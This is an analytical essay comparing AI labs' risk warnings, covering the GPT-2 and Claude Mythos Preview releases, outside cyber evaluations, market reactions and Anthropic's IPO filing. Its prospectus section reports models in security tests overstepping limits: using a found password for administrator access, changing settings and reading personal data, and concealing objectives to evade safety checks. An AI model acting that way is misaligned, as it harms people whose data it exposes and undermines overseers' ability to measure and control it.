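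Two of Altman's former colleagues who co-wrote the 2019 announcement defend the caution on different grounds. Miles Brundage, once a policy lead at OpenAI, objected in 2025 when the company published a similar account of its own history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the account treated every concern as alarmist unless someone could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". His argument is about how to make such decisions, since a precaution can be reasonable when it is taken even if the danger never arrives.

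Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, compared his 2019 forecast to a trade in which an investor is right about the direction of a market but goes broke waiting for it to move. That is a fair description of the GPT-2 warning. But the announcement did not say when the harm would come or how capable a model would have to be to cause it, so a lack of harm could never quite refute the warning.

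### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was much easier to check. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that maintainers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

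Anthropic could not publish the unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so for many of the flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work backward from the string to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had them in April. OpenAI had no equivalent way to make its claims about GPT-2 checkable later.

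Anthropic then gave the model to people who could fix software problems, through a program called Project Glasswing. Besides Microsoft and JPMorganChase, the launch partners included Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. The restricted release therefore cost Anthropic less than not releasing the model at all would have, so it is somewhat weaker evidence that the company was sincere.

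On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI had called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces to computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. The comparison suits Mythos far better than GPT-2, because Anthropic's partners had specific flaws to repair before attackers got a similar tool. No patch can protect the public from fake news articles, and OpenAI's delay provided little more than time for discussion.

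### What outside testers measured

The first independent test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

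The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's whole network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". AISI noted that nobody was defending these networks and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected systems once inside them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

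In April, Anthropic estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but that estimate soon looked wrong. On April 30, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier noted that GPT-5.5 was already on sale to everyone. He also pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when its user gave it more help.

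AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and the gap opened again.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at "The Last Ones", Mythos would still come out ahead by chance, by this much or more, almost one time in five. Looking at many tests together can give a firmer answer, and the research organization Epoch AI did this in June.

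Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, meaning turning the flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both abilities, which Anthropic had conflated. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, the two models had seemed equal because some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

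The index suggests a better estimate of how long Anthropic's lead would last. If the rest of the industry stayed on trend, it would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, about seven months after the announcement and near the low end of Anthropic's estimate. The company overestimated how long a competitor would take to get close to the model, but perhaps not how long one would take to match it.

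The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded in the standard public catalog. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in free usage, and a great many people were looking for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. Nobody has published that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching.

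Users' reports point in different directions:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said that it had not found any entirely new class of flaw.
- Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.
- The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their leader saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.
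- AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The curl result is less damning than it sounds, because other AI tools had reportedly already searched that code and may have left little to find. AISLE's claim is also limited, because recognizing a flaw that someone else has found may be easier than finding it first. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, so the practical gain probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

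### When the public got access

On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that block work on hacking and much of biology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer such requests instead. Anthropic gave the version without the hacking safeguards, Mythos 5, only to its existing partners.

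A week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Safeguards that tell a defender's request from an attacker's are difficult to build. Anthropic was probably able to release Fable 5 sooner because it instead blocked nearly everything that looked like hacking, which it admitted many users found too strict.

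Public access lasted three days. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company decided it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed the method and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a weakness of this size would practically stop new releases across the industry. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company's own April warning had made officials nervous. By October, Anthropic was again offering its strongest models to outside security teams, in a program with three levels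 of access.

OpenAI soon did something similar with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it delayed in August because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra had reached the "critical" level for such abilities and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of them at first. Two days later, everyone else got the model without those strongest abilities. Labs now mostly hold back one ability rather than a whole model, which costs them less because they can still sell the new model to nearly all their customers.

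### What patching and harm followed

By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing them. This is a problem for the whole strategy, because a flaw that a partner has found but not repaired is still there when the next capable model arrives. The nine weeks before Fable 5 were a short time to fix software that power companies and hospitals depend on. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that time was running out to prepare for attacks that use AI, so they apparently did not think the head start had solved the problem.

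Evidence of harm is harder to interpret, because a warning that leads to precautions can prevent the harm that would have confirmed it. GPT-5.5 partly avoids this problem, because it was close to the early version of Mythos and was freely available from April. Skeptics could point out in June that its release had not led to a cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the more dramatic readings of Anthropic's warning, but six weeks is a short time, and GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at exploitation than the version Anthropic had given its partners.

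Some of the clearest damage came during security tests, which the restriction did not cover. Anthropic disclosed in July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in these tests. Limiting which customers can use a model helps against criminals, but the lab and its contractors still have to run the model to find out what it can do.

### The two cases compared

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
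| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the claim specific? | Partly: it named kinds of misuse, but no scale or date | Yes about abilities, with named software and hashes; vague about the harm to expect |
| Did anyone check it? | Universities tested the text, and others copied the model; nobody could see private misuse | AISI tested it within weeks, and Epoch AI compared it with other models |
| Did it hold? | The text was convincing, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse | Yes for exploiting flaws; unclear for finding them; too early to say for harm |
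| How long did the restriction last? | Nine months, until OpenAI published everything | Nine weeks for a public version without hacking abilities; outsiders still had to apply for those in October |

People often cite GPT-2 as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about Mythos. OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do but wrong, at least in 2019, about what people would do with it. Anthropic's claim about Mythos's abilities has held up under harder testing than OpenAI's ever faced, but its forecast of severe consequences is the same kind of claim that OpenAI got wrong. A reader can therefore accept the AISI results and still be skeptical of the forecast.

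Neither company could control when others would build a similar model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 was not particularly useful because others could copy the model so easily, though it might set a precedent, according to The Decoder. Mythos was much harder to copy, but AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. If so, every lab that builds a better coding assistant also gets closer to a model like Mythos, even if it isn't trying to.

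### Models that staff doubt they can ever release

Labs also keep models to themselves for ordinary reasons, so an unreleased model is not by itself a warning. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

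*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. By November, they said, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. These models were far more capable than anything on sale, and in some internal tests the companies had found them difficult or even impossible to contain. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training stronger models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use or sell narrower products to a limited group.

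OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company dismissed the concern, which gives the report some weight. But the report is much harder for outsiders to check than the Mythos announcement, because its sources were anonymous and the public has no test results for these models to compare with AISI's.

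The danger is different too. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, because strangers might misuse them, and a company can reduce that risk by choosing its users carefully. The employees in November were worried about losing control of the models themselves. Choosing users carefully reduces that risk much less, because a model that its makers can't contain is dangerous even on their own computers, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown.

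## What do the warnings do to investment?

In May 2026, the month after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, investors put $65 billion into the company. The deal valued Anthropic at about $965 billion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*. Amodei had spent years describing the dangers of his own technology, and his warnings didn't prevent the company from raising the money.

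It is harder to say whether the warnings helped, and the size of the round doesn't settle it. Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first. Investors would have wanted a share of that growth even if its chief executive had never mentioned extinction. Nobody publishes a list of the funds that declined to invest in Anthropic because of the warnings.

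The price investors paid for Anthropic looks like a bet on growth. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts it at 20.5 times the company's annualized revenue of $47 billion. If sales doubled within a year, the same price would be about ten times revenue. Fear may have raised the price somewhat, but expected growth could explain all of it.

### Why a believer might still buy

An investor can fully believe an extinction warning and still buy shares in a frontier lab. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and she is choosing between the lab and a supermarket chain. If everyone dies, both investments are worthless, so the risk gives her no financial reason to prefer the supermarket. She might object morally to funding the lab, but if others would supply the money anyway, she may decide that refusing achieves little.

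In theory, widespread fear of extinction should push up long-term interest rates, because people who doubt that they will live to enjoy their savings have less reason to save. Those rates did reach their highest levels in years in September 2026, but inflation, government debt and a war in the Middle East were pushing them up at the time, so the rise is very weak evidence of fear about AI.

A disaster that investors would survive matters more to a company's share price than one that would kill everyone, because investors would still bear the losses. A break-in can drive away one lab's customers, and a law that halts the training of large models would hurt every lab and its suppliers. Share prices should therefore respond more to a credible threat of delay than to a warning about the end of the world.

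### The sell-off of September 14, 2026

Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on Saturday, September 12, and Altman and Musk backed him over the weekend. American markets were closed until Monday, so investors had time to absorb the news before they could trade on it. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reported these moves for the Associated Press after the markets had closed:

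| Share or index | What it is | Change on September 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | The main supplier of chips for training AI | −3.4% |
| SoftBank | A Japanese company that is a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Kospi | South Korea's share index, dominated by two chipmakers | −3.3% |
| SpaceX | Musk's rocket company, which gets part of its business from AI | −2% |
| Adobe | Design software | +5.3% |
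| Autodesk | Software for engineers and architects | +7.8% |
| S&P 500 | 500 large American companies | −0.5% |

Nvidia did better than most chipmakers. 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the chip industry, fell 5.86% and that every company in it lost value. Teradyne, which makes equipment for testing chips, fell 13.3%.

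The cloud companies, which rent out computing power from huge data centers, mostly rose instead. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that at 11:26 that morning Google's parent Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft was up 1.6%, and Meta, which builds data centers mainly for its own use, was up about 1.4%. Amazon was down about 1.6%. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since the S&P 500 sector that includes them closed 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft's sector closed 1.67% lower, but it also includes Nvidia, so its fall is weak evidence of how Microsoft itself closed.

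#### Why the buyers of chips gained

Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the split comes from who pays whom. Nvidia earns money when other companies build data centers. If AI stopped improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building and keep earning money from the data centers they already had. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which greatly increased its cash flow.

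Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $90 billion of it on data centers, leaving $10 billion. If a slowdown let it cut that spending to $50 billion, it would have $50 billion left, five times as much, even with no new customers. Chipmakers and builders would lose the other $40 billion in sales.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, offered a different explanation, that Meta and other AI developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Both explanations may be partly right for Meta, but a fall in Alphabet's shares supports Luria's. They dropped more than 12% on October 29, after the company reported investing more in the quarter than its business had brought in, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen mit Verlusten, Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026). Investors who sell a company's shares because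 it spends heavily on AI would welcome a reason for it to spend less.

#### Other news on the same day

Investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates that Monday. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose above $108 a barrel after attacks in the Middle East. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates two days later.

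These worries had eased by the close. Oil finished the day only 1% higher, at $105.68, and the bond yield was 4.98%, against 4.96% on Friday. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Oil and interest rates might explain a general decline, but they don't easily explain why chipmakers lost nearly 6% while software companies gained 5% or more.

The cause of SoftBank's fall is much less clear. In an interview published on the same Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay a large payoff for SoftBank. Some of the 10.7% drop was probably a reaction to that delay, but nobody can tell how much.

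### The arithmetic for one share

To separate Nvidia's fall from the market's, an event study needs an estimate of how strongly the share usually follows the market, which analysts call its beta. Assume that Nvidia's beta is 1.8, meaning that it typically moves 1.8% when the market moves 1%. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% on September 14, so

expected move = 1.8 × (−0.48%) = −0.86%

unexplained move = −3.4% − (−0.86%) = −2.5%.

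The choice of beta makes little difference here because the market hardly moved. The unexplained fall is 2.8% with a beta of 1.2 and 2.2% with a beta of 2.5. The true figure is probably a little larger, because Nvidia is such a large part of the S&P 500 that its own fall lowered the index.

Chance is a bigger problem, because share prices move every day for no obvious reason. If Nvidia's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2% (again an assumption), a move of 2.5% or more, up or down, happens on about one day in five. Nvidia's fall on its own is therefore weak evidence that Amodei's call had any effect.

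Comparing whole industries gives a much better answer. On September 14, a fund of software and cybersecurity shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the largest one-day gap on record. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported the figure from Dow Jones data in *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑*. This comparison removes much of the effect of oil and interest rates, because news that affects both funds equally cancels out. The record gap came on the first trading day after the call, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

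A price fall also gives a rough idea of how seriously investors took the call. With the same assumed beta, the chip index had an unexplained fall of about 5%. If a real slowdown would cut the value of chip shares by 40%, that fall implies that investors raised their estimate of its probability by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or about 12.5 percentage points. If a slowdown would cut their value by only 20%, the increase was 25 points. Investors seem to have still considered a slowdown unlikely.

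### Danger or delay?

Amodei's essay contained both a frightening forecast and a call to slow down, so the timing alone can't show which of them moved prices. The pattern of trading suggests it was the call to slow down. Investors sold companies that profit from a race to build data centers and bought some that a slower race would help. Software shares, for example, had fallen earlier in the year because investors expected AI-powered competitors to undercut software companies, and Choe counted them among the shares that limited the market's losses. If investors had simply become afraid of AI, they should have sold the companies that build and use it, including Alphabet and Meta.

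In the days before Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and one of his former colleagues put the risk of extinction above 10%. On September 10, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) presented a spoof list of risk factors in which the company realizes that "terminal" is a bad word for its value. Choe dated the jump in investors' concern to the weekend of Amodei's request. AI shares had already been under pressure for some time, though, because many investors thought they were too expensive.

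#### Cybersecurity companies

Movements in cybersecurity shares are the hardest to interpret. On September 14, CrowdStrike rose 13.9%, Palo Alto Networks 13.1% and Okta 12%. Investors may have decided that dangerous AI would make customers buy more protection, or they may have been relieved that AI tools would take longer to replace what these companies sell. The investment bank Evercore ISI argued that demand for security and monitoring would continue even if labs developed models more slowly, which could fit either explanation.

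The announcement of Mythos Preview in April raised the same question. A model that finds software flaws can do some of a security company's work, but it also makes attacks more likely and so makes that work more valuable. As Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could also use the model. CrowdStrike's shares closed at a record $235.38 on September 14, so they had regained any losses after the April announcement within about five months. The record price doesn't show how investors judged Mythos at the time, because much else happened to the company and the market in between.

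### The recovery

Chip shares began to recover on September 15. 钛媒体's *美股半导体股集体反弹，高通涨超4%* gave two reasons for the rebound. The first was that President Trump had phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference the previous day, and dismissed talk of AI's dangers as a hoax. Huang agreed that there would be no slowdown. The second was that the bank Citi had told clients that fears of lower AI spending were overdone and that the fall was a rare chance to buy.

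By September 21, the chip index had more than made up its loss. On the day of the sell-off, it was down 6% at 11,114.65, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese business newspaper, so it must have closed at about 11,824 the Friday before. A week later, it stood at 12,279.52 during trading, nearly 4% above that close, according to the newspaper's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至3%，报12279.52点* (2026). Holloway (2026) reported in *The Weekly Close* that chipmakers rose and software companies fell over the week to September 25, the reverse of September 14.

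The recovery suggests that investors stopped expecting a slowdown. They had good reason, since no lab had announced a halt to training. Luria said on the day of the sell-off: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, also doubted that a major slowdown was coming, because the leading labs had just committed to large new infrastructure investments. He still called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). But unrelated good news could also have lifted chip shares during that week, even if investors still took the call seriously.

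Ordinary financial worries did more damage that autumn:

- In mid-October, the chip index fell by more than 11% in a single week, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026). Investors were worried about the cost of financing AI.
- On October 22, the Nasdaq, an exchange with many technology companies, had its steepest daily fall since early June after company results revived doubts about AI spending, CNA's *S&P 500, Nasdaq end sharply lower* (2026) reported.
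- On December 4, Nvidia was down 7.36% during trading, more than twice its loss on September 14, as investors asked whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for their infrastructure. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reported the fall.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). The most quoted part is a warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the whole sentence, which is more careful than the headlines. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. It gave no probability in that sentence and didn't say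 whether its management shared the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed out that Amodei had been blunter in public, putting the risk at 10% to 25%.

#### How long the list was

Risk factors filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. In SpaceX's prospectus they took up 38 of more than 250 pages, about 15%, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the number of words:

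| Company | Words on risk in its IPO filing |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum (quantum computers) | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of how dangerous its technology is. Quantinuum wrote more than three times as much about risk as Meta had, although quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to civilization. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). Many of Anthropic's pages cover familiar business problems, such as losing key staff, relying on a few large customers and owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power it may not need.

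The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that the prospectus changed the character of Anthropic's warnings. Talking about extinction had done the company little harm for five years and had helped set it apart from its competitors, whereas investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. This is true, but a lawyer who thought extinction very unlikely would still have advised Anthropic to mention it, because its chief executive, Amodei, had talked about it so often. Investors therefore learn very little from the sentence that they could not have learned from his speeches.

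The specific admissions are more informative, because a company has no reason to invent them. In its account of the security-test break-ins, which involved four of its models, Anthropic wrote that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. It also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure whether they are aligned. Claude also does some of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it.

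#### Insurance

Anthropic told investors that no single insurer might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" either. For an investor, this matters more than the sentence about extinction. Insurers normally cover part of a company's worst losses. If they can't, a disaster far short of extinction, such as one that harmed thousands of people, could still bankrupt Anthropic. Shareholders could then lose everything they had paid for their shares, but no more, and the victims would bear whatever the company couldn't pay.

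Anthropic also pointed out that a disaster it hadn't caused could hurt it. A serious incident at any frontier lab might turn the public against the whole industry and bring sweeping new rules, which would hurt even careful labs. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason, besides any moral one, to want every lab to be careful.

#### The cost of its own opinions

In the risk factors of its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company was already in court with the Pentagon over the limits it had set on military use of its models, so investors could see that the risk was real.

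This passage counts against the view that the warnings are purely a sales technique, because in it Anthropic told prospective investors that its outspokenness could lose them money. But the company also used its concern for safety to attract the same investors. Its founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay noted that it courts business customers by emphasizing safety. A reputation for caution can win corporate customers while losing political allies, and the prospectus doesn't show which effect is larger.

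### The November listing

Anthropic increased the size of its offering, then sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history. Trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price fell back during the day, and the Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported a gain of 17%, which puts the price at about $97.

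Buyers had been given 93 pages of risks, but they still wanted more shares than Anthropic was selling at $83. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and they ended the first day about $14 higher, so it could in principle have raised nearly $14 billion more from the same shares. This shows that the warnings hadn't scared off enough buyers to spoil the sale. It doesn't show that investors liked the warnings, because companies often set the offer price a little low to make sure that everything sells.

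Anthropic's total value depends on how many shares are counted. Euronews put it at about $2 trillion at the opening price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. With that many shares, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.7 trillion at the first day's close. A value of about $1.3 trillion at the offer price would imply fewer than 16 billion shares, a count that might leave out employees' stock options, for example. By the wider count, Anthropic was worth about 50% more than in May.

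On September 6, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. It closed below that. The shortfall is only weak evidence that the warnings made in between lowered the company's value, because traders had already seen about a 40% chance of it.

Several other causes could have lowered the price too:

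- Interest rates: expected future profits are worth less today when rates are high, and most of Anthropic's profits lie in the future. Fears about rates were driving down AI shares in mid-October, according to CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026).
- Doubts about AI spending: by October 30, the sell-off had wiped about $2 trillion off the value of Nasdaq companies since the start of the month. EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026) took that estimate from The Guardian.
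- Computing suppliers: analysts at PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had expected investors to pay less for the shares unless Anthropic showed that it had a credible plan to buy computing power from several suppliers after 2029.
- Legal form: Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh the long-term good of humanity against its shareholders' profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this.

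Investors may dismiss a chief executive's fears as talk, but a legal duty to consider humanity could one day oblige the company to act on them, for example by keeping a profitable model off the market. Investors seem to have drawn the same distinction between talk and action in September, when chipmakers' shares fell nearly 6% in a day because of a call to stop building quickly. The first-day rise in Anthropic's shares can't show whether investors discounted them for this duty, because the banks that set the $83 price may already have allowed for it.

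## What do the warnings do to where researchers work?

A frontier lab has to attract researchers as well as money, and the people it wants could work almost anywhere. Some observers think talk of catastrophe draws in safety-minded people who want to help prevent it, while others think such talk drives them out. Individual careers support both claims, so the question is which effect is larger.

### Companies founded out of fear

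Fear of AI helped to create two of the leading labs. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The two of them co-founded OpenAI that December. *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, describes it as a company founded to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

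Amodei later worked at OpenAI and came to distrust it. In 2019, while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top item was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building AGI first. Altman agreed, but Amodei then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, which made the promise nearly worthless, according to the New Yorker's account as quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

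The founders of both companies believed that AI was dangerous and that somebody would build it regardless. The danger alone would be a good reason to stay out of the field, but someone who also thinks AI is inevitable may see the danger as a reason to join, so that careful people are among the builders. Most arguments about whether researchers should stay or leave center on this reasoning.

### Who joins, and why

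Joe Carlsmith is a clear example of a recruit who took the danger seriously. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he eventually led a team that studied whether AI would arrive soon and fast and be "big" and "bad". In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

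He may be less typical now than he once would have been. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by August 2026 Amodei was warning staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not for the mission. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one insider's impression, but it fits Amodei's complaint. The warnings may have attracted much of the early staff, while later recruits joined when the company's shares were rising very quickly.

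Even when a move is well documented, the reason for it can be unclear. Lilian Weng, who once ran safety research at OpenAI, reportedly returned in late July 2026 to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. Seven weeks earlier, Altman and Pachocki had written that automating everything would be dangerous. She may have returned because the work is dangerous and she wants it done carefully, or because she finds it the most interesting job in the field.

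Surveys don't help much either. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts didn't ask whether these estimates affected where people wanted to work, but the results do show that many people see a real chance of catastrophe and stay in the field.

### What the hiring figures measure

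Two firms have published figures on movement between the labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks the careers of more than 650 million people in its own database. Zeki, a company that collects data on technical talent, calculates how many researchers and advanced engineers a lab hires for each one who leaves.

| Lab | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
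| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | – | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). Fortune (2026) published Zeki's figures.

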